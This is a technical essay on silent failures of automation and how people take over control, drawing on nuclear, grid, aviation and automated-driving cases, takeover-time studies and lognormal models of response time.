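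The missing rod positions caused more trouble than the false power readings. The crew could not confirm that all the control rods had gone in, so their procedures required them to act as if the reactor might not have shut down. *Staff Actions Resulting from the Investigation of the August 13, 1991, Incident* (Taylor, 1992) reports that in the first 15 minutes the crew were also running emergency procedures, coping without normal communications, and checking control room indications against local instruments to work out what still functioned. While they were restoring the reactor's water level, the pressure fell and a pump injected water that they had not intended to add. They had no training for a loss of all annunciators and no written procedure for restoring the failed supplies, so they relied on experience.

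Staff declared a site area emergency at 06:00 and restored power 34 minutes after the fault, according to an early notice from the NRC (1991). The reactor reached cold shutdown after 13 hours. The plant's owner judged the operators' response effective and appropriate in its *Safety Assessment Report of 8/13/91 Site Area Emergency Event*. The NRC agreed that the reactor was safe throughout, largely because the instruments classed as essential to safety had separate power supplies that did not fail. But its inspectors thought the plant had relied too heavily on operators to sort through misleading indications.

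Ibarra (1993), in *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*, counted 110 substantial losses of annunciators or plant computers at American reactors from January 1985 to March 1993, or about one per reactor every seven years. The annunciator losses lasted two hours on average, and operators were unaware of some of them. Ibarra considered the added risk small. In 319 reports of reactor trips, he found none that operators could have prevented if a failed alarm window had been working. He also expected that any further disturbance would immediately alert operators to a loss they had not noticed.

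The 2003 blackout is a counterexample to that last argument, at least outside nuclear plants. Three major lines failed before FirstEnergy's operators reported the problem with their alarms. Unlike a reactor trip, which is hard to overlook, a power line can disconnect without anything changing in the control room. Ibarra's conclusion also left out periods when reactors were shut down and many automatic protections were off. More than half of the annunciator losses happened at low power or during shutdown.

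### Too many alarms at once

A single fault can set off hundreds of alarms. If a pump stops, the flow falls, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each change may trigger its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. The American standard ISA-18.2 counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. The British guide EEMUA 191 treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running. After a major upset, it considers fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes manageable. It considers more than a hundred excessive, because the operator will probably stop using the alarm system.

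These limits are low because the operator has to read each alarm, work out what it means, decide whether it needs action and perhaps act. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has a minute for each. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about five seconds per alarm.

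Designers can rank alarms by urgency, or suppress those that merely follow from another. Suppression can let a new loss go unnoticed, so the operator should be able to see which alarms are being suppressed. Nuclear operators also change what they pay attention to. Ibarra explains that so many signals become abnormal after a reactor trip that the crew stops correcting individual conditions. They concentrate on maintaining a few safety functions and rely on better-protected instruments.

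On 4 November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The aircraft's monitoring system, which shows faults in order of priority with the actions for each, produced dozens of messages. The pilots checked that the aircraft was controllable and had enough fuel, then stayed in a holding pattern near Singapore for about 50 minutes while they worked through the messages. When the system displayed an instruction to move fuel between tanks, they decided against it because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he had switched from asking what had failed to asking what still worked. They landed safely with all 469 people on board.

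Several things made this possible that other crews can't count on. Five pilots were in the cockpit because two were involved in a training check, whereas many airliners fly with two. The aircraft also stayed controllable, so the crew could spend 50 minutes on messages. And the monitoring system ranked its messages, although there were far too many of them. The case shows that a crew can manage a flood of alarms if somebody keeps the machine stable while others read them. It is poor evidence that a lone operator could do the same with a process that is getting worse.

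### Drivers with and without a prompt

When an accident happened without a warning, the accident report can't show what would have happened with one. Two experiments on a test track in Sweden come closer to that comparison. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, used a Volvo that seemed to drive itself while a hidden test driver controlled it from the back seat with a second steering wheel and pedals.

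In one experiment, participants supervised a system that steered and controlled the car's speed, but they remained responsible for the driving. The car ahead suddenly swerved, revealing an object in the lane, and the system gave no warning. A third of the drivers reacted late or not at all and crashed. Some drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this requirement made no difference to how many crashed or how they responded. The finding casts doubt on using hands on the wheel as a sign that the driver is ready.

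In the other experiment, the car did all the driving and the drivers did not have to supervise it. They did one drive by hand for comparison and others with a short or a long period of automation, all under 15 minutes. Shortly before a hazard came into view, the car signalled them to take over. Every driver did so, nobody crashed, and they drove about as well as they had after a period of manual driving.

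The contrast is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of a prompt alone, because the drivers in the two experiments had different responsibilities and met different hazards. The prompt also came before the hazard was visible, so the drivers could get their hands and eyes ready. Pipkorn thinks this timing probably explains why her results were better than those of earlier simulator studies. She also suggests that some of the drivers who crashed did not understand that they had to act, which fits with the car having handled everything until then. A cleaner test would vary only the prompt and keep the hazard and the type of automation the same.

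The participants were all Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving, and a test track is calmer than a road. Even so, the prompt probably accounts for a good part of the difference, because the prompted drivers had been free to stop watching the road, which should have made their task harder. But a car can prompt its driver only about losses it detects, so the good result does not apply to silent failures, which by definition come without a warning.

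### What the equipment should show

Operators therefore need equipment that reveals a loss even when the failed system can't report it. The evidence for particular devices comes mainly from accidents, which have no comparison group. Ibarra notes that in 1993 his office knew of no applied method for calculating how much worse operators perform without annunciators.

A heartbeat is a signal that a device sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate receiver sounds an alarm when the signal stops. FirstEnergy's servers did something like this when they paged the computer staff, but the message never reached the people running the grid. After the restart, the alarm program was running but still produced no alarms, so checking whether a program is running is not enough. A better heartbeat would test the whole path of a real alarm. For example, the system could process a simulated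 line failure once a minute, and the receiver would wait for the resulting alarm. If the receiver alerted operators after two missed alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the failure within about three minutes.

Waiting longer before sounding an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the report of a real failure. Suppose the safety filter on the tank from the earlier sections sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds, and 1 per cent of the signals are lost at random. If the receiver sounds an alarm after one missing signal, it reports a failure within 5 seconds. But the filter sends 17,280 signals a day, so the receiver also gives about 173 false alarms. A rate of one alarm every ten minutes would allow only 144 a day for the entire plant. If the receiver waits for three missing signals in a row, false alarms fall to about one every two months, since 0.01³ × 17,280 is roughly 0.017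 a day, but a real failure takes up to 15 seconds to report. If the learned controller jams the valve open at 9.00 metres just as the filter fails, that delay can use up 15 of the operator's 40 seconds.

If a filter on a learned controller never intervenes, the controller may be behaving well or the filter may have stopped working, and the filter's log looks the same in both cases. The heartbeat should therefore also include a dangerous test command that the filter has to reject, sent on a path that can't reach the valve.

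**Operators should have a display of what still works.** According to the Task Force's companion report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators continually aware of which monitoring tools were working. The crew at Nine Mile Point had to work out which instruments they still had, one by one, during an emergency. A status display with its own power supply would have saved them that work. It should list the functions that still work, as the captain of Qantas 32 tried to do in his head, and show the current mode, such as the control law on an Airbus.

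A recorder stuck at 100 per cent is worse than a blank one, because it looks like a measurement. Each reading should show its age, and should disappear or change colour when it is too old to trust. The Cambrian display had a different fault. It showed restrictions that the trains were not receiving. A mode display should therefore show what has reached the machine rather than what somebody requested.

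**Instruments independent of the failed system.** The back-panel meters at Nine Mile Point, the clearest success in these cases, worked because they did not depend on the power supplies that had failed. Independence is harder to achieve than to claim, as the Cambrian check shows. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, warns that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power. Two learned systems that judge a robot's position from the same camera may both go wrong when the lens is dirty, so a separate distance sensor would be a better check. Aircraft designers apply the same idea when they use other sensors to calculate a backup airspeed. This backup can keep the autopilot engaged.

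The instrument also has to measure something useful. A few of FirstEnergy's charts were wired directly to the network and worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which was little help in detecting the failing lines. Operators also have to believe accurate information when they receive it. Neighbouring companies phoned FirstEnergy with independent, accurate reports, but its operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms.

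An ordinary gauge shows the present state of the process but not how much margin remains before the point of no return. Grid operators can assess this margin with contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or generator and checks whether the rest of the grid could carry the load. The Task Force's simulations showed that after the line failure at 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could no longer withstand some further single losses without dangerous overloads. The company did not run a contingency analysis that afternoon and did not routinely run them.

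The regional coordinator did have the tool, but it too failed silently. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the grid model every five minutes so that he could correct an error. He fixed it but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch. The tool was effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04, about two minutes before the collapse began. A margin display therefore needs its own regular signal to show operators that it is still running.

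For the tank, the display could show the time left before the operator must start closing the valve. With the level at $L$ centimetres and rising at $r$ centimetres a second, and no water leaving, this is

$$t = \frac{1000 - L - 5r^2}{r}.$$

At 9.00 metres the answer is 40 seconds at full inflow and 95 seconds at half inflow, even though the level gauge reads the same in both cases. A second figure should show how much valve travel remains, which would have revealed the growing leak described in the previous section.

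Margin displays are especially useful with learned controllers, because operators often can't tell from the controller's behaviour whether it is keeping the process under control. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that human intervention protects little when people detect a deviation too late or lack the information, time or authority to act. Many safety filters already calculate whether the process is still recoverable, so designers could show operators the result with little extra work. But a display that depends on the filter fails when the filter does, so a separate computer with its own sensors should calculate the margin as well.

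## How much time a person needs

A display that shows the time left helps only if the operator can respond within that time. Drivers usually make their first control movement a few seconds after a request to take over, but they need longer to regain steady control. The slowest drivers take several times as long as the average. In a control room, where the operator may first have to work out what has gone wrong, a response can take many minutes.

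### From the first glance to steady control

An operator who has to take over goes through roughly six stages: noticing a change, looking at the process, understanding its state, deciding what to do, acting, and making corrections until the process is steady. The stages overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel before knowing the reason for the takeover request. Researchers mostly measure takeover time, which runs from the request or failure to the first deliberate control action. This leaves out the time spent making corrections, and researchers can't tell from it whether the driver understood the situation before acting.

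*Automation aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports how quickly 17 Volvo employees responded when a car prompted them to take over on a test track. They played a game on a tablet while the car drove. Most had looked up and put their hands on the wheel within 2 seconds of the request, and most looked at the dashboard display before the road. To switch off the automation, they had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. They did this after an average of 2.9 seconds when the car had been driving for 4.5 minutes, and after 3.5 seconds when it had been driving for 14 minutes.

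Most of that difference came from four people who, after the longer drive, let go of the buttons too early and had to try again. Without them, the average falls to 3.1 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues think these drivers had not mastered the controls and doubt that tiredness was the cause. Takeover time therefore depends on the design of the switch as well as the person.

*Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, examines what happens after the handover. In their simulator, the car followed a motorway traffic jam at 40 miles an hour until the traffic cleared, then returned control after a warning of either 5 or 50 seconds. The 16 drivers could not take over before the warning ended, and they met no hazard afterwards. Each driver experienced each warning twice, once after playing Tetris during the automated part and once without the game.

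After the long warning, drivers averaged 63.9 miles an hour over the next minute, compared with 60.7 after the short one. The gap had mostly closed by the end of the minute. Pampel and colleagues take the higher speed to mean that the drivers were better prepared for the open road. That is plausible, but a driver who speeds up slowly may just be careful.

Surprisingly, after the short warning, drivers who had not been playing the game took up to 25 seconds to settle into a steady position in the lane, while those who had been playing showed no clear settling period. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept people alert, or that the idle drivers had been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. The difference could also be chance, because the study had only 16 people and average lane keeping over the whole minute did not differ significantly between the conditions.

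Other estimates of the time to regain steady control vary just as much. Pampel and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Merat and others in which it took up to 40 seconds, while Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study on public roads in which every driver was steady within 5 seconds. A limit of about 15 seconds is sometimes given, but it is only a rough guide. The time depends on what counts as steady and how demanding the road is. Even 5 seconds is longer than most average takeover times that researchers report.

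Pipkorn and colleagues point out that takeover time does not predict how well people drive afterwards, although a slow takeover leaves less time for everything else the driver has to do. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, Liang (2026) studied 57 drivers in a simulator. Those who finished their evasive manoeuvre within a second of taking control performed worse than those who took a little longer, probably because they rushed and overreacted.

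Liang also found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings looked at the road and pressed the takeover button sooner, but that how well they then drove depended more on their spare capacity, the margin between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A more insistent alarm may therefore make drivers respond sooner without improving how they then drive.

### Takeover times in driving studies

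*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the fast end, people braked for a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. The slowest average came from a study in which the car counted down for a minute.

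The range is so wide partly because people take longer when they can. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within individual studies, which separates the effect of one factor from differences between laboratories.

| Change in the situation | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
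| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
| A request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, signal type and anticipation each rest on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

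People took control a second faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment, a large gain when the average is 2.72 seconds. Participants in a takeover study also know that something will probably happen in the next half hour, whereas a real driver or operator may go months without a failure. The published averages therefore probably underestimate how long people need when failures are rare. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and many had about 20 participants.

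People with no reason to hurry can take far longer than the average. Eriksson (2017) notes in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* that the sudden change of task creates a spike in workload. In an experiment he ran with Neville Stanton, 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and they were slower when they had been reading a newspaper. These times reflect both how fast the drivers could respond and how fast they chose to, so a driver who took 26 seconds may not have needed that long. But designers who see only times from urgent tests will underestimate how long people take when they are free to look around first.

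Road tests in California gave much shorter times. Liang cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers there in which four manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Manufacturers employ test drivers to watch the car and intervene, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly a driver who has been reading would take over.

The driving studies also provide little evidence about learned controllers. A hidden person drove the Volvo, and the automation in Pampel's simulator held a constant speed behind the car in front. The drivers in these studies did not have to interpret an odd decision by the machine. After a learned controller has done something unexpected, people can probably look up and grab the controls as fast as before, but understanding the situation is likely to take longer, by an amount these studies did not measure.

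### Minutes in the control room

A driver who looks up can usually see the problem through the windscreen, but a control room operator has to infer it from readings, some of which may be wrong. Operators therefore spend most of their response time working out what has happened. The crew at Nine Mile Point needed 34 minutes to restore power, and FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to report their missing alarms.

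The best-known figures for control rooms come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. They estimated that the chance a crew has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event is 100 per cent one minute after its alarms sound, 10 per cent after ten minutes, 1 per cent after twenty and 0.1 per cent after thirty. Nuclear designers therefore avoid relying on operators in the first minutes after a fault.

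Swain and Guttmann based these values largely on expert judgement, and they apply only once an alarm has drawn the crew's attention. In a silent failure, the total response time also includes the time before anyone notices.

### The chance of being too late

Human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at a task, treats lack of time as a race between two quantities:

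$$P(\text{too late}) = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}}).$$

The time required varies between people and between occasions, so it has a distribution instead of a single value. The formula covers only responses that come too late, so an analyst has to add the chance that the operator acts in time but does the wrong thing.

Takeover times have a lopsided distribution. Nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second, but a few people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, often describes this shape well. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their data better than an ordinary bell curve, although their data were averages from studies and not the times of individual drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues took logarithms of individual times because those were skewed too. With a median of $m$ seconds, a standard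 deviation of $s$ on the logarithmic scale and a time budget of $t$ seconds, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{too late}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose the median is 4 seconds and $s$ is 0.6. For a budget of 7 seconds, $\ln(7/4)$ is 0.56, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.93. About 17.5 per cent of a standard bell curve lies above that value, so the same share of drivers would be late. The first row of this table gives this result and those for longer budgets, and the other rows use different assumptions.

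| Median | Log standard deviation | Average | Late at 7 s | Late at 10 s | Late at 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.6 | 4.8 s | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 s | 0.4 | 4.3 s | 8.1% | 1.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 s | 0.8 | 4.1 s | 14.5% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

The takeover times of the slowest drivers matter more than the average, because these are the drivers who respond too late. In the first row, a time budget equal to the average of 4.8 seconds would leave 38 per cent of drivers late. The third row has a lower median and average than the first, but more than twice as many drivers are late with a 20-second budget. A designer who compared two alarms by average takeover time could therefore choose the more dangerous one.

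Assuming a bell curve is also risky. With the same average and spread as in the first row, a bell curve predicts that fewer than one driver in a million would take longer than 20 seconds, while the lognormal curve predicts about one in 270. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals in the 129 studies may have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

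A log standard deviation of 0.6 is slightly pessimistic compared with the experimental results. Liang lists the mean and spread of takeover times for 28 conditions from three studies, and if the times are lognormal, their log standard deviations range from about 0.26 to 0.56. But those participants had volunteered, received instructions and expected to take over, so real drivers probably vary more. Samples of 20 people can't show whether 0.6 is too high, because an event that affects one driver in 270 usually won't occur in a sample that small.

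People often have less time to respond than it seems. Driving researchers usually measure the time budget up to the collision, but the driver has to start braking or swerving before then. If the collision is 10 seconds away and the manoeuvre takes 3 seconds, the driver has 7 seconds to respond, and the share of drivers who respond too late rises from 6.3 to 17.5 per cent. Any delay in detecting the failure, such as the tank receiver's wait for missing heartbeats, further reduces the time available.

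The time budget can also vary. If it has a median of 10 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.3, and doesn't depend on how quickly the driver responds, the combined log standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.67$ and the share of late drivers rises to 8.6 per cent.

In practice, people who have more time to take over also take longer to do it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton in which average takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget, an increase of nearly half the four extra seconds. The example above uses the same distribution for every budget, so it probably overstates the benefit of a longer one. The extra time drivers take may still be useful if they look around before acting.

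The formula also works for control rooms. From ten to thirty minutes, Swain and Guttmann's estimates lie close to a lognormal curve with a median of 4.6 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.6. The driving example has the same log standard deviation, but the median here is almost seventy times as long. At one hour, their estimate of one failure in 10,000 is several times higher than the curve predicts. A heavier tail makes sense because a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation may not find the right one even with more time.

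The same curve gives a rough check on the tank whose valve jumps fully open when the controller disengages. If the controller was holding the level at 8 metres, the operator has 250 seconds, and more than half of operators working at the pace of a nuclear crew would be too late. At 9.70 metres, the operator has 37 seconds, and almost all would be too late. These figures are too pessimistic, because a tank with one valve is much easier to diagnose than a reactor. Still, 37 seconds is enough only for a response the operator has practised, with no time to work out what went wrong first.

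### Adaptive time budgets

Most driving studies give every driver the same amount of time to take over, usually seven seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds on the road, and recommendations in the studies that Liang lists range from 5 to 15 seconds. Any fixed time is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. If the request comes very early, a driver who can't see any problem may take it for a false alarm.

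Liang proposes that the car should instead predict how long this driver will take in this situation, add a buffer, and issue the request that far ahead. The buffer guards against predicting too short a time, which could lead to a crash, whereas predicting too long a time only makes the driver wait a little. The buffer also gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after taking control.

To find a suitable buffer, Liang had the 57 drivers take over in nine situations that combined three traffic densities with three levels of a memory task. The time budget was always 7 seconds. All the drivers took over without an accident, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Takeovers went best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver had taken control.

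This result is weaker evidence for a buffer of that length than it seems. Every driver had 7 seconds, so the buffer was 7 seconds minus the takeover time, and the drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left had taken over within about 2. These quick takeovers went better, perhaps partly because some happened in easier traffic, but the experiment doesn't show that slower drivers would have done as well if they had been given more time.

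The drivers also said how much time they wanted, which is more direct evidence, though only of preference. Those who had taken 2 seconds wanted a total of about 8, and those who had taken 5 wanted a little over 10. The extra time they wanted was fairly stable, with a median of about 6.4 seconds for the quickest drivers and 5.3 for the rest. By these figures, the car should alert a driver who is likely to need 5 seconds about 10.3 seconds before the limit. This remains a proposal because nobody in the experiment drove with such a time budget.

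How long a driver needs is also hard to predict. Liang compared several sets of inputs, and the best model had a typical error of 1.1 seconds, which is large for responses that last a few seconds. Some of that model's inputs, such as how soon the driver checked the mirrors, are available only after the takeover has begun, so a car could not use them to decide when to ask the driver to take over. A model may also be least accurate for the rare, very slow driver who most needs the extra time.

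An adaptive budget also requires the system to predict when it will reach its limit, as it can with a motorway exit or roadworks. Liang explicitly excludes sudden emergencies, which in her view call for an automatic fallback or a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The loss of a safeguard is often such an emergency. The time left then depends on the state of the process, and no warning strategy can extend it.

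Designers can still apply the idea beforehand by having the controller keep a larger margin when the operator is likely to be slow. In the tank with the open valve, the level rises 0.8 centimetres a second, so giving a busy operator 30 more seconds would mean holding the water 24 centimetres lower.

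## Abrupt handover to manual control

A larger margin gives an operator who receives full control in one step more time. Designers have good reasons to hand over control that way. When an autopilot disconnects completely, the pilots know that it is no longer flying the plane. They don't have to guess which functions it is still performing, and they and the autopilot can't work against each other, as happened on the approach to Nagoya. An abrupt handover is also the quickest way to remove an untrustworthy controller from the process. If a learned controller has begun to behave oddly, engineers may not trust any part of it, and withdrawing it gradually only prolongs the bad commands.

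The case for abrupt handover is strongest when the controller's data are wrong, because a controller working from false data can appear to be working normally. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, examined 13 flights on which Airbus A330 and A340 airliners lost reliable airspeed readings. On seven of them, an autopilot came back on during the event. In two of those cases, two speed readings agreed but were both false. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) warns that an autopilot using such readings can move the control surfaces in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed therefore has the crew make sure that the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director (a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer) are all off.

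The drawback is that the person suddenly has to do the whole job, often straight after an alarm.

### Startle and surprise

An abrupt handover can both startle and surprise an operator. Startle is a reflex. A sudden loud noise or jolt makes a person blink and tense up within a fraction of a second, and the heart beats faster. This can happen even when the person expects the noise, as with a runner waiting for a starting pistol. The reflex soon fades, but a pilot or driver may already have moved the controls too far. Surprise is the reaction to events that contradict what a person expected, and it can last until the person finds an explanation that fits. It doesn't require a noise. For example, an operator who discovers that a gauge has been stuck for an hour is surprised but probably not startled.

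Startle mainly affects the size and timing of the first movement, whereas surprise affects the choice of what to do. According to the BEA, surprise has this effect because people act on their mental picture of a situation, which may be wrong. They can give a well-practised response to a specific signal almost without thinking. Following a procedure takes longer, because they must first recognise that it applies. If the signal doesn't fit their picture at all, they have to build a new one, which is slow and leaves little attention for anything else. People under a heavy workload may also disregard an audible alarm, especially if it seems to contradict what they see.

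*Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes preliminary results from MAN4GEN, a European project that tested airline crews in two simulators. The crews knew only that they would fly an approach with fairly low fuel and a thunderstorm moving away from the airport. All of them had to abandon the landing. Air traffic control then gave them a new heading, but the autopilot did not respond when they selected it, so they had to fly by hand. As they switched the autopilot off, the simulator produced a bird strike. In the Boeing 747 version, one engine failed and two others surged (the airflow through them became unstable). Reducing the power would have stopped the surging.

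The crews had more trouble than the researchers had expected. In the 747 simulator, two-thirds of the crews wrongly used the procedure for several failed engines instead of the one for surging engines. In the Airbus A320 simulator, only three of eight crews stabilised the engines. Six returned to the runway they had taken off from or to a parallel one, although they could expect a tailwind there. All the crews landed, but some skipped checklists or made unstable approaches.

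These mistakes fit the description of surprise better than startle, since the crews mostly made poor decisions and did not jerk the controls. The experiment doesn't show how much the handover contributed, because the bird strike came at the same moment and no comparison group faced the same engine trouble with the autopilot working.

### Air France 447

The best-documented abrupt handover took place over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Flight 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the autopilot and automatic thrust on. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 flight hours, and the pilot monitoring him had 6,547. The BEA used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

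Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings fell. At 02:10:05, the autopilot disconnected with a loud signal. The flight controls changed from normal to alternate law 2, and the automatic thrust disconnected about three seconds later. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls."

A gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds. The pilot flying, who was not used to the control law, responded by moving the stick from side to side, almost from stop to stop. He also pulled it back, and the nose rose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

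At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. He then read out messages from the failure display in no clear order. None of them clearly indicated the airspeed fault. One included a maximum speed but none included a minimum, which the BEA thinks could make a crew worry about flying too fast and so raise the nose. The monitoring pilot noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend.

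The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 02:10:49 the pitch was down to a little above 6 degrees, the roll was under control, and the speed on the left display had been correct again for 13 seconds. The aircraft was at about 37,500 feet and had lost a good deal of speed, but it had not yet stalled.

Two seconds later the stall warning started again, and this time continued. The pilot flying pushed the thrust levers to full power and pulled the stick back again. Automatic trim, which still works in alternate law, moved the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over the next minute. The aircraft stalled and reached a maximum height of about 38,000 feet. By then all three speed displays were correct and showed 185 knots.

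At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking control. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later, when the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. At about that time the stall warning stopped. The pilot flying had wrongly held the nose up, which led the computers to reject the angle-of-attack readings. When he correctly pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

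Startle explains the beginning of this sequence better than the rest. The BEA considered the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand and attributed its size partly to startle, but it could not say why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll or the failure messages, or carrying out a climb he had wanted before the failure.

The pilot had needed to do little in the first seconds. The BEA simulated the flight up to 02:10:54 without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. He had to correct the roll, but he didn't need to change the pitch sharply or quickly.

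The flight controls stepped down from normal law to alternate law 2, which kept the automatic trim and the limit on load factor, but the crew went from watching to doing everything else within about three seconds. They had to fly by hand at high altitude, set the thrust, find the fault and decide between themselves who was leading. The captain had implicitly chosen the less experienced copilot as his deputy, but the other copilot had begun to take the lead even before the failure.

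The handover therefore made it clear that the autopilot was not in charge, but not which pilot was. The cut-off was also incomplete, because the crew left the flight director on, and its bars disappeared and came back several times. For ten seconds of the climb, their target was a climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute, and later it was 1,400. Nobody can be sure whether the pilot flying followed them. But it is dangerous to show climb commands to a pilot who needs to stop climbing, so this part of the accident is an argument for a more complete cut-off.

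### Crews who lost their airspeed and survived

A fatal accident is weak evidence of how people usually cope, because its investigators start from the failure. The BEA also studied the 13 other flights, all of which ended safely. The autopilot disconnected on every one, and on 12 the flight controls stayed in alternate law until landing. Apart from deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, and all of them got the autopilot and automatic thrust back.

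The surviving crews don't seem to have understood the fault much better than the crew of flight 447. Four of the 13 failed to identify it as unreliable airspeed. The BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure for it, including the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. It also compared the accounts of 17 crews in similar situations, two of them from the same 13 flights. These crews found the situation hard to analyse, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening.

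In the 13 crews, the pilot flying did well to put the flight path first, either holding a normal cruising attitude or descending to gain margin. Five crews descended on purpose, each after a stall warning. The crews managed this without a correct diagnosis, which suggests that the first task after an abrupt handover is easier than it looks if the operator keeps the process steady and leaves the fault for later.

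For some of these crews, the handover from automatic thrust was also gentler than the handover from the autopilot. On ten of the flights, when the automatic thrust disconnected, the engines stayed at their current thrust until a pilot moved the levers. On five flights this lasted more than a minute. Freezing the thrust avoids a sudden change, but the BEA warns that if the engines are at low power at that moment, the thrust may not suit the aircraft's attitude.

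A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 resembled the accident more closely. After ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and they pushed forward just as hard. Over four minutes the load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g, enough to lift unbelted passengers out of their seats, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. Pilots can therefore recover from violent first movements if they correct them soon enough.

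Flight 447 more likely ended differently from the 13 other flights because the pilot kept pulling back on the stick and nobody stopped him than because of how long its speed readings were wrong. Its left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first, and the later losses came after the stall. On one of the other flights, a speed reading was invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds without a break.

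These flights can't be used to calculate a success rate. The BEA left out the TAM flight because it had no report from the crew, and only surviving crews can write reports. Other crews may have briefly lost their airspeed readings in incidents that nobody studied. The comparison does show that crews can survive losing the autopilot, automatic thrust and normal law together at cruising altitude, even when they misread the situation.

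### Two Airbus events in 2026

In two recent events, the pilots could trust even less of what they had. Both investigations are at an early stage, and their findings may change.

On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf was approaching Heathrow when one of the air data units that supply its airspeed and altitude failed. According to the BEA's preliminary notice, *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, the failure triggered a stall warning, and the crew flew in alternate law and declared an urgency. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* adds that they abandoned the approach and ran their checklists in a holding pattern.

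On the second approach, another stall warning sounded at about 3,000 feet. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch describes a "potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre", during which the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet. The crew declared a mayday and landed with no reported injuries. The investigators have not said that the aircraft stalled or that a pilot made a mistake.

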